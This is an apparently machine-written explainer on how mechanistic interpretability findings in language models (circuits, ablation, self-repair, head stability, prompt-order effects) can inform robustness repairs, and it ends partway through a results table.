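# How interpretability findings can be turned into robustness and alignment improvements

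## What does it mean to turn an interpretability finding into an improvement?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers design a large language model's training process, but training sets the model's billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down the procedures those weights carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore search the trained model for the parts behind a given behaviour, then alter those parts to see whether the behaviour changes.

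Many of these researchers also hope that knowing which part of a model makes it repeat a false claim or comply with a harmful request will let someone change that part and leave the rest alone. The model would then be more robust (its answers would hold up when the input changes in ways that should not matter) or better aligned (its behaviour would be closer to what its developers and users intend). In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) include this hope when they define the field's aim as understanding a network's decisions, in the sense of being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work up to mid-2026. They say that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms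 makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

### How a transformer builds its answer

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers at each text position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It starts out as a vector that stands for the token itself, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one block of neurons, and every one of these components takes the current vector as input, computes a new vector and adds it to the stream. At the end of the stack, then:

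final vector = starting vector + sum of all head outputs + sum of all neuron-block outputs

The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix, which gives every possible next token a score. The higher the score, the more probable the token. Because the final vector is a sum, the score is a sum as well, with one contribution from each component. (A normalisation step rescales the vector along the way. For a single fixed input, researchers can usually treat it as a constant factor.)

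An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A rule called the causal mask limits each position to itself and the positions before it. The head computes how well each of these positions matches the current one, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and writes a transformed weighted average into the stream. A neuron works at a single position. It responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to the response.

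A model's activations are the vectors and responses it produces as it runs. A feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as French text or a polite tone. Models appear to hold many more features than their vectors have dimensions, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a large dictionary of directions trained to reconstruct each activation from only a few entries. A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

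Researchers intervene on the model to find out what it does use. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, or replace it with its average, and see what changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another to test whether those activations cause a behaviour. Steering means changing activations while the model runs, usually by adding a vector, to change what it does. Localisation is the search for the components that cause a behaviour. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out one task, and its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour when run alone.

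### A worked example with three heads

Suppose a model has only three heads that matter and gets this prompt: "Ana lives in Lisbon. Her brother came to visit from Porto. Where does Ana live?" Head A favours the city next to Ana's name, head B favours the city that follows the verb "lives", and head C favours whichever city came last. The table gives invented numbers for how much each head contributes to the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, so a positive total means a correct answer. The right-hand column is for a different prompt: "Ana lived in Lisbon for years. She now lives in Porto. Where does Ana live?"

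| | Brother prompt (right answer: Lisbon) | Move prompt (right answer: Porto) |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Head B | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Head C | −2.3 | +1.8 |
| Total | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Total without head C | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Total with head C at half strength | +0.75 | +0.70 |

On the brother prompt the total is −0.4, so the model gets the answer wrong. If Lisbon and Porto are the only candidates, that gives Lisbon a probability of about 40%. Without head C the total is +1.9 and the probability rises to 87%. Removing head C seems to both explain the error and fix it. The model has a position bias, meaning that its performance changes with where information appears in the prompt, regardless of what the information says, and head C is the source.

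On the move prompt, however, removing head C turns a correct answer into a wrong one. "The last city is the right one" is a spurious cue, an input property that matches the right answer in training but not in general. Training rewards the use of such cues because they are often correct. If four prompts in five resemble the move prompt and the rest resemble the brother prompt, removing head C lowers accuracy from 80% to 20%, but a researcher who tests only on brother prompts sees it rise from 0% to 100%. The damage on the move prompts is a side effect, an unwanted change that a repair causes in other behaviour.

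Halving the output of head C corrects the model's answers to both prompts, as would any strength between about 11% and 83%. But that range depends on these two prompts. Suppose that on a third prompt, heads A and B together favour the wrong answer by 1.0 and head C favours the right one by 1.6. The intact model gets this prompt right by 0.6, but halving head C's output makes it wrong by 0.2.

Researchers have found real heads of both kinds. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) describes a method that fits an adjustable gate to every head, once with pressure to keep the gates open and once with pressure to close them. Heads that stay open despite pressure to close are "facilitating", and ablating them hurts performance on the task. Heads that close despite pressure to stay open are "interfering", and ablating them improves performance, as with head C on the brother prompt. These labels are specific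 to the task. *Successor Heads* (2023) documents one head that continues ordered sequences, such as days or numbers, and also completes acronyms. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small (2019) perform at least two different tasks. That estimate is based on human judgement of ten SAE features per head, though the researchers confirmed one head's double role by ablation, without the SAE. Ablating such a head shows that it is important but not what it is important for, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out.

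The table also oversimplifies by treating the heads as independent. In a real model, later components take the output of earlier ones as input, so removing one head changes what others add, and sometimes they make up for the loss. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) gives an example with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In the model it studied, the strongest of these heads solved the task alone with about 98% accuracy, but removing it lowered accuracy by only about 1% because the weaker heads together did nearly as well. A researcher who relied on that ablation would have concluded that the strongest head hardly mattered.

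### From finding to improvement

The example suggests an order of work that begins with localisation, which may start from easily obtained signals such as large activations or a successful probe. These signals only identify candidates, so the next step is a causal test. Barez and colleagues propose three measures for it. Necessity is the share of the model's performance on a behaviour that disappears when researchers ablate the component. Sufficiency is the share that remains when they ablate everything else. Specificity is the size of the component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and on a set of control behaviours. For head C, with the move prompt as the only control, specificity is 2.3 / (2.3 + 1.8), or 0.56, whereas a head that affected only the brother prompts would score 1.

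The developer then has to choose what to change, which need not be the component the search found. A developer who knows about head C might scale its output, retrain a few weights around it, steer the stream away from the last city, or leave the model alone and write prompts so that the decisive fact comes last. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) sorts the internal options into three families. The first scales, removes or replaces activations at run time. The second adds a vector to the activations or the weights. The third retrains selected weights, typically with one objective for the new behaviour and another that penalises drift from the old. In the paper's comparison, retraining gives the strongest and most lasting control but takes the most resources, while run-time changes take few resources and are reversible, but are more sensitive to the wording of the prompt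 and more prone to side effects.

After the change, the repaired model must pass two checks. It must be tested on inputs that were not used to find or tune the repair, with different wordings, topics and lengths. It must also be tested on abilities that the repair was not meant to affect. In the example, removing head C fails on the move prompts, which no further study of the brother prompts would have revealed.

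The survey by Zhang and colleagues divides this process into the three stages named in its title and uses them to organize more than 200 papers. Locating is diagnosis, steering is intervention, and improvement covers alignment, capability and efficiency. The scheme is useful because it separates two uses of the same operation, such as zeroing a head to learn whether it matters (diagnosis) and zeroing it in a deployed model (intervention). It has no separate stage for testing on new inputs or checking for side effects, though the survey rates each family of methods on side effects.

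### Explaining, controlling and improving

Explaining a behaviour, controlling it and improving the model are separate achievements. Researchers have explained a behaviour when they can say which components produce it and how, and when that account predicts the effects of interventions. They control it when they can change it on purpose. They have improved the model only when the change is useful outside the experiment, works on new inputs and has benefits that outweigh any harm it does elsewhere.

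One can have any of these without the next. Barez and colleagues stress that even a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control, since other parts of the model may take over and an intervention that works in one setting may not transfer to another. Control without a full explanation is also common. Adding a vector can change a model's behaviour while acting on several features at once, by routes nobody has traced. An experiment by Ahsan and colleagues (2025), described by Zhang and colleagues, achieved control without improvement. It replaced a model's internal representation of a patient with one associated with men. The pronouns in the clinical vignette changed from female to male, and the model's answer on whether the patient was at risk of depression changed from yes to no. This is good evidence that the answer depended on gender, but it did not make any patient's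 assessment more accurate. Improving accuracy would require deciding when gender should count, altering the model accordingly and checking its predictions against real cases.

### Actionable interpretability

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that the field lacks a standard for practical success more than it lacks methods. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. A developer who was going to retrain the model anyway has not acted on the finding about head C, however accurate it is. The definition covers more than repairs, since a doctor who overrides a model's prediction or an auditor who withholds approval may also be acting on an insight.

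Actionability varies in degree along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. "Head C may be relevant to robustness" scores low on both. "Run head C at half strength" is concrete but untested. The same instruction scores high on both when it comes with measured gains on fresh prompts and measured effects on other tasks. Work that scores low can still be useful. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a 2021 study that described neuron blocks as a kind of key-value memory, which recommended no particular action but later inspired methods for editing the knowledge stored in models. Validation matters more for anyone who wants better models, because the definition of actionability requires only that an insight guide an action, even if that action makes the model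 worse.

The paper gives several reasons why so little of the research leads to practical improvements, starting with incentives. Journals and conferences accept work for its novelty, and reviewers may dismiss a demonstration of practical value as mere engineering. Studies also often use small models and artificial tasks, focus on predicting one next token when real use involves long outputs, and make few comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as prompting. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough. Deployment is also difficult because the techniques take specialist knowledge, and most of them need access to weights and activations, which the companies behind the most powerful models seldom give to outsiders.

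The authors offer researchers a checklist:

1. Define the problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify who could act on the result, such as developers, practitioners or policymakers.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Carry out the proposed action and demonstrate its effects.
5. Evaluate on large models and realistic data.
6. Judge success by practical measures: whether the result beats standard methods, holds across settings, leaves other abilities intact and gives its audience explanations they can use.

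*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion post by the same group, illustrates the first item. It is better to start by asking why a model makes things up when it answers medical questions, and whether knowing why can reduce the error rate, than to start with a method, as in "We analyze attention patterns."

Some researchers object to this standard. David Bau, who works on interpretability at Northeastern University, has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this point and say they want a standard for judging the field, not a requirement for every paper. They also concede that practitioners will want decisive evidence that methods based on a model's internals outperform the alternatives for little extra effort, and that this evidence does not yet exist for many lines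 of research.

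## How do researchers find the parts a model relies on, and do the findings hold for other prompts?

One of the most closely studied circuits is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how this model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. This task is called indirect object identification.

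The measure of success is the logit difference, which is the score of the indirect object (the right name) minus the score of the subject (the wrong name), like the totals in the three-head example. Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. It ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

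A simple procedure solves the task in three steps:

1. List the names that have appeared (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

The researchers searched backwards from the model's output to its input using path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for everything that comes later in the model. Path patching replaces it only along chosen routes, so it can test whether one head affects another directly. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated.

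In the first round, Wang and colleagues tested which heads directly affect the final scores. Replacing the output of any one of three heads in the later layers greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59, and further tests showed that they copy whichever name they attend to. The researchers called them Name Mover Heads.

To find out why the Name Movers attend to Mary and not to John, the researchers next patched the routes into these heads' queries. A query is the vector that a head matches against earlier positions to determine where it attends. This second round found four more heads, and a third round found the heads that feed those four. The full circuit has seven types of head.

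| Head type | What it does in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token Heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record that the name is a repeat |
| Induction Heads | At the second "John", produce the same signal by using the record left by the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | At the last position, pick up the repeat signal and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
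| Name Mover Heads | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Take over the copying if someone removes the Name Movers |

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the prompts with unrelated names, and left the neuron blocks untouched. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the whole model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%.

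A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still be incomplete. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within about 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. But it did worse on a second test, completeness, which checks whether removing the same heads from the circuit and the model changes both by the same amount. The full circuit passed this test when the researchers removed heads at random or one type at a time. When they searched for the most damaging choice of heads, the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Completeness matters more for planning a repair, because a repair changes the model and faithfulness is measured with the circuit's own heads intact.

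### Changing the prompt

If the three-step procedure is right, the model should fail when the prompt also repeats "Mary", because step 2 would discard both names and leave nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they added a third "John" instead, that share was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence did not cause the errors by itself. The researchers used an internal finding to predict a lack of robustness, although they concede that someone could have found these prompts without it.

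The prediction was only partly right. A model that followed the three steps literally would have had to guess, but GPT-2 small still preferred the right name on more than three-quarters of the prompts. Nainani and colleagues (2024) investigated this by comparing the whole model with the original circuit run alone. They used two sets of prompts, DoubleIO and TripleIO, which mention the indirect object two and three times respectively.

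| Prompts | Logit difference, whole model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The model gets worse as the prompts get harder, but the circuit taken out of it does not, and on TripleIO prompts it scores more than twice as high as the model. This is an artefact of the ablation procedure, and it arises as follows:

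1. The circuit is a list of heads at particular positions. The Duplicate Token Heads belong to it only at the second "John", because nothing else repeats in the base prompts.
2. In a DoubleIO prompt, "Mary" repeats too. In the whole model the Duplicate Token Heads also work at the second "Mary" and mark that name as a repeat. The S-Inhibition Heads pick up both signals, so the evidence against "John" now competes with evidence against "Mary".
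3. To run the circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with averages. The signal at the second "Mary" is outside it, so the ablation erases that signal.
4. The only repeat signal left is the one for "John". The S-Inhibition Heads turn the Name Movers away from "John", and the Name Movers copy "Mary" with little competition.

The task is therefore easier for the isolated circuit than for the full model, and a prediction of the model's robustness based on the circuit alone would have been much too high. A faithfulness well above 100% is a reason to check what the ablation removed.

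Nainani and colleagues also repeated the search on the new prompts and recovered every head in the original circuit. The connections between heads overlapped with the original ones by 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. The original list of heads therefore held for the new prompts, but the three-step account of what those heads compute did not. A developer repairing the model could have found the right heads with the original search, but would still have to test the whole model on prompts of each kind to set the strength of any change.

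The artefact also shows that position matters. Many automated search methods give each head or connection a single score for the whole prompt. If a head's effect on the right answer is +0.8 at one position and −0.7 at another, its score is 0.1 and the search may discard it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) scores connections separately at different positions. Because prompts differ in length, the method first divides them into spans that play the same role, such as "first mention of the subject", and compares matching spans across prompts. Knowing the position helps with planning a repair, because a run-time change can be limited to one position, whereas an edit to a head's weights affects every position. Scoring by position does not prevent the DoubleIO problem by itself, because spans defined for the base prompts don't include a second "Mary". The search also has to include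 prompts that contain one.

### When the order of the prompt changes the mechanism

In the name task, the model used the same heads for every kind of prompt. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found a task where the heads a model uses depend on the kind of prompt. They gave Llama-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, short lists of objects and asked it to pick out, say, the fruit. When the list came before the question, a small set of heads in the middle layers selected the matching items. At the end of the prompt, the queries of these "filter heads" represent the criterion ("is this a fruit?"), and the heads attend to the items that meet it.

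The causal evidence for this is strong. The researchers copied the queries from a prompt about fruit into a prompt that asked for a vehicle, and in 86% of cases the model then chose the fruit from the second prompt's list. The transfer also worked between languages and list formats. Disabling the 79 filter heads, under 2% of the model's total, cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5% on prompts that the intact model had answered correctly. Disabling 79 random heads left accuracy at 99.6%.

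When the question came before the list, the effect of copying the queries dropped to nearly zero. Llama-70B was equally accurate in both orders, at 99.32%, but it mostly used another method when the question came first. In that order, the model can check each item against the criterion while processing it and store the result at that item's position. It can't do this when the list comes first, because the causal mask prevents the items' positions from attending to the question, so it has to apply the criterion at the end.

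Sen Sharma and colleagues tested for such stored verdicts by replacing each item's vectors with vectors for the same word in a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46.09% when the question came first but stayed at 96.06% when it came last. They could also mislead the model by planting a positive verdict on a wrong item, again only when the question came first. The two methods are not exclusive, since queries taken from question-first prompts still had some effect when copied into question-last prompts.

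A developer who located the filter heads on list-first prompts and then adjusted them would be changing heads that matter much less when users ask the question first. The developer could not have detected this from accuracy, which was the same in both orders, although reordering the prompt lowers accuracy on other tasks. The safest course is to locate the relevant parts separately for each prompt order that users are likely to produce.

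Smaller changes can matter too. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, made trivial edits to the templates of multiple-choice questions, such as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and tested 50 open models. They measured interactions, meaning the effect that a group of input words has jointly, over and above the effects of its smaller parts. For two words, with v standing for the log-odds of the right answer when only the listed words are visible:

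interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

They called an interaction unstable if the edit reversed its sign, more than doubled it or cut it by more than half. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When an edit changed the model's answer, about half of the important interactions reversed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most were unstable (60% to 80% in the cases plotted). Interactions were more stable in larger models, in instruction-tuned models and when prompts included worked examples.

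These results show that an unchanged answer is poor evidence that the computation is unchanged, so tests of a repair on other wordings should include prompts that the model already answered correctly. The results concern combinations of input words, so they do not show that the model switched to different heads.

### Other components make up for a loss

Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Mover Heads by accident. They removed all the Name Movers at once to check for any they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the name, most of which had not been copying it before. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

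McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled out dropout as the general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. They removed one layer's attention output at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared its direct and total effects. The direct effect is what a component itself adds to the score of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers remove the component and let later components react. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though removal may also disrupt later components, which would make it larger. It was smaller because a later attention layer increased its own contribution, and late neuron blocks that normally lower the preferred token's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these reactions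 restored about 70% of the lost score.

In the earlier three-head example, removing head C was supposed to raise the total on the brother prompt from −0.4 to +1.9. If later components undid 70% of the change, the total would reach only about +0.3, and a slightly harder prompt would still fail.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that there is no fixed correction for this effect. They removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text, and measured self-repair as the expected drop in the right token's score minus the actual drop. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount for a given head varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing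 the head raised the score.

Part of the compensation, possibly 30%, came from the normalisation step rather than from another head or neuron. This step divides the final vector by a factor proportional to its length. The output of a head that supports the likely answer usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies every remaining contribution. Researchers therefore cannot treat this step as a constant when they compare runs with and without a component. The effect also depends on how the head is removed. For one head in a small model, setting the output to zero shrank the factor on every token tested, whereas substituting the head's output from unrelated text shrank it on about 91% of them.

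Self-repair can hide a component's importance, as with the induction heads described earlier. Because of it, deleting a component that causes a fault may also leave much of the fault in place. Sen Sharma and colleagues ran into a similar problem when changing one filter head at a time had little effect on the model's answer. They then trained a mask to select a set of heads based on the effect of changing them all at once. Someone planning a repair can do the same, although changing more heads brings more risk of side effects.

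More recent work suggests that models counteract changes even when no component has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so research on GPT-2 could easily have missed it.

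The researchers then changed the strength of one layer's contribution. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added more in the same direction, which resembles self-repair. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this opposition may be why effective steering can require amplifying a feature to as much as ten times its highest normal value, and that steering along directions the next layer leaves alone might work better. They have not tested either idea, but both give developers a reason to measure the effect of a change several layers after the point where they made it.

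### More than one circuit can fit

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

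The researchers tried both of the field's main strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Many different circuits reproduced the network's output without error, and each had several consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it. To test a match, the researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Incompatible algorithms passed this test perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several different places in the network.

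Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a large language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown. The two circuits for the name task, one with backup heads and one without, suggest that it also occurs outside toy networks. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic response, which is to accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it, rather than search for the one true explanation. That suits someone who wants to repair a model, but two circuits that fit equally well may still imply different edits. Researchers can choose between them by making the edits and comparing the results on new prompts.

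Such comparisons are becoming easier to run. *CircuitKIT* (2026) presents a software library with thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms, six diagnostic tests, matched baselines and tools for applying the results. Disagreement between algorithms is a reason not to edit weights based on a single search, but agreement would not prove that a circuit is unique, since the algorithms may all miss the same alternatives.

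### Heads differ between training runs

Developers replace their models often, so it matters whether a finding still holds after retraining. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of 26 designs, changing only the random starting weights between runs of the same design. They trained most designs 50 times, and those the size of GPT-2 small five times. For each attention head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention patterns. A head's stability is the average similarity of these best matches, where 1 means a perfect counterpart.

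In a model with eight layers, stability was 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models and with longer prompts, though the longest prompts had only 50 tokens. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads also tended to be more important to the model than their neighbours, so a developer cannot simply ignore them.

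This measure compares where attention heads attend, not what they write into the residual stream, and the largest model tested had 124 million parameters. Even so, developers should treat an instruction such as "halve the output of head 6 in layer 9" as specific to one trained model. If they retrain from scratch, they have to look for the head again, and the new model may have no close equivalent. The study did not cover fine-tuning, which starts from the existing weights.

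Bali and colleagues found that training with AdamW, an optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights towards zero, made heads considerably more stable between training runs than training with plain Adam did. They also found that the residual stream varied much less between runs than individual heads did. A repair targeting what the stream represents might therefore be easier to recreate in a new model than one targeting a particular head, though the developer would still have to find the corresponding direction again.

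## Why does a model answer worse when the context comes last?

A multiple-choice reading test consists of a passage (the context), a question and a list of options. Language models answer much less accurately when the passage comes at the end of the prompt than when it comes at the start, even though the information is the same. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) measured this failure, traced it to the causal mask and used that explanation to partly correct it.

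The experiments covered 21 open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families. All are decoder-only models, the usual design for chatbots, in which the causal mask applies to the entire text. The questions came from four datasets: SciQ (science), LogiQA (logic problems from the Chinese civil-service exam), and RACE-M and RACE-H (English exams from Chinese middle and high schools). Each question had four options, and the model's answer was whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability.

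Models averaged 69.26% accuracy when the prompt gave the context first, then the question, then the options. When the context came after the question and options, average accuracy was 54.54%, a gap of 14.72 points on tests where guessing scores 25%. Every model did worse with the context last, by 10.0 to 18.6 points. Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Flash, with its thinking mode off, fell from 87.35% to 75.50%.

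*It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) tested nine models and found that putting the context before the question raised accuracy by up to 31%, but it did not explain why. Ok and Lee later considered three possible causes.

### Unfamiliar format or forgotten options?

The researchers first considered training data as a possible cause. The examples used to teach models to follow instructions usually put the passage before the question, so a prompt in the other order might be unfamiliar. If so, instruction-tuned models should have a larger accuracy gap between the two orders than the base models they came from. In nine matched pairs, the average gap was 14.70 points for the base models and 14.12 for the tuned ones. The researchers also added up to five solved examples in the context-last format to the prompt, but five examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

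These tests make the training explanation unlikely as the main cause, but they do not rule it out. Base models have also read a great deal of text in which the passage comes first, and five examples are very little practice. Some models did benefit, with Qwen3-0.6B gaining 11 points and Gemma-2-2B almost 9. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks* (2024) suggests that fine-tuning might do more. It found that the passage influenced a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on RACE questions equally whether the passage came before or after the question. However, this does not show that the model was equally accurate in both cases, and if the options stayed at the end of the prompt, they came after the passage either way.

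The second possible explanation was that the models forget the options. Models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt, which is where the options are when the context comes last. To test this, Ok and Lee asked the models to repeat each option word for word. The models succeeded 94.7% of the time with the context last and 93.5% with it first, so forgetting does not explain the errors.

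### What the causal mask hides

The third candidate was the causal mask. The table shows which parts of the prompt each part can read in the two orders. (Within its own part, a token can read only the tokens before it.)

| Part of the prompt | Order: context, question, options | Order: question, options, context |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Context | Question, options, context |
| Question | Context, question | Question |
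| Options | Context, question, options | Question, options |
| Final position, where the model answers | Everything | Everything |

The options row contains the problem, because the option vectors can depend only on what the options can read:

- context first: option vectors = f(context, question, options)
- context last: option vectors = f(question, options)

When the passage comes last, replacing it with unrelated text would not change the option vectors. Suppose the passage says that a museum closes on Mondays, the question asks which day it closes, and option B is "Monday". If the passage comes first, the model can record at option B that the passage supports it. If the passage comes last, the vector at option B can represent only a day of the week that might answer the question, and the model cannot go back and update it after reading the passage.

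The final position can read both the passage and the options, but Ok and Lee argue that combining them there is too much work for one position, because it has to compare four options with a whole passage using option vectors computed without the passage. They prove that those vectors contain no information about the passage beyond what the question and options already give. This does not prove that the answer must be wrong, and they note that an ideal model could still make the comparison at the final position.

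The table also shows a second route that this account leaves out. When the passage comes last, its positions can attend to the question and the options, so the model could mark the sentence about Mondays as support for option B while processing it. Llama-70B did something similar in the list task described earlier, storing a verdict at each item when the question came first. Ok and Lee's experiments do not explain why models use this route so little in reading tests.

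### Models that read in both directions

If one-way processing causes the gap, models that process the prompt in both directions should not have it. Ok and Lee compared several designs.

| Models | How they process the prompt | Context first | Context last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 decoder-only models | One way | 69.3% | 54.5% | 14.72 |
| FalconMamba-7B | One way | 72.2% | 54.0% | 18.23 |
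| Flan-T5 (four sizes) | Both ways | 68.0% | 65.7% | 2.30 |
| BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT | Both ways | 21.7% | 21.7% | −0.02 |
| Dream-7B | Both ways within a block | 77.6% | 78.0% | −0.43 |

The gap of 0.02 points for BERT and its relatives shows very little, because these older models scored no better than guessing in either order and so had no accuracy to lose. Flan-T5 can do the task, so its small gap is more informative, although its training also differs from that of the decoder-only models. The best evidence comes from Dream, which generates text by filling in blanks over several passes. It is about as accurate as the better decoder-only models, and its accuracy barely changes with the order.

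FalconMamba has no attention heads. It reads from left to right and compresses the text into a running state, and its gap is larger than the decoder-only average. The underlying cause is therefore one-way processing, which the causal mask imposes in a transformer.

Ok and Lee also tested the 21 models without the passage. Accuracy was about the same as when the passage came last, so on average the models gained almost nothing from a passage placed after the options. The passage accounted for 80% of the prompt's influence on the prediction when it came first and 34% when it came last, according to a gradient-based estimate.

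Gemini gained a little under half as much from a passage placed last as from one placed first. It scored 66.43% without the passage, 75.50% with it last and 87.35% with it first. But a large model does not necessarily do better than the 21 small ones. Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, scored 47.00% on LogiQA without the passage, 46.70% with it last and 66.82% with it first, the largest gap that Ok and Lee observed. Models make better use of a late passage when there are no answer options to match. Ok and Lee had ten models write free-form answers to questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading dataset, and scored them by word overlap with the correct answer. The average score was 17.26 without the passage, 49.53 with the passage after the question and 61.18 with it before. When the researchers added four irrelevant passages, the difference between the two orders grew from 11.66 to 15.14 points.

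The gap on multiple-choice questions was about 6 points on LogiQA, 7 on SciQ, 21 on RACE-H and 25 on RACE-M. Ok and Lee attribute this variation to length, since the RACE passages are several times longer. But the datasets with shorter passages also leave less room for a gap, because models answered 87% of SciQ questions correctly even with the passage last, and only 39% of LogiQA questions with it first. The mask hides the passage from all four options, so it alone doesn't explain why the gap was 22.4 points when the right answer was option A and 9.9 when it was option D.

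### Blocking and restoring the path

The comparison between designs is indirect, because the models differ in more than the direction of reading. Ok and Lee therefore changed the flow of information inside the 21 models themselves. For each repair, the share of the gap it closes is:

share closed = (accuracy after repair − 54.54) / (69.26 − 54.54)

| Change | Starting accuracy | New accuracy | Difference | Share of gap closed |
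|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block attention from options to context (context first) | 69.26% | 42.46% | −26.8 | |
| Patch the option vectors (context last) | 54.54% | 60.49% | +6.0 | 40% |
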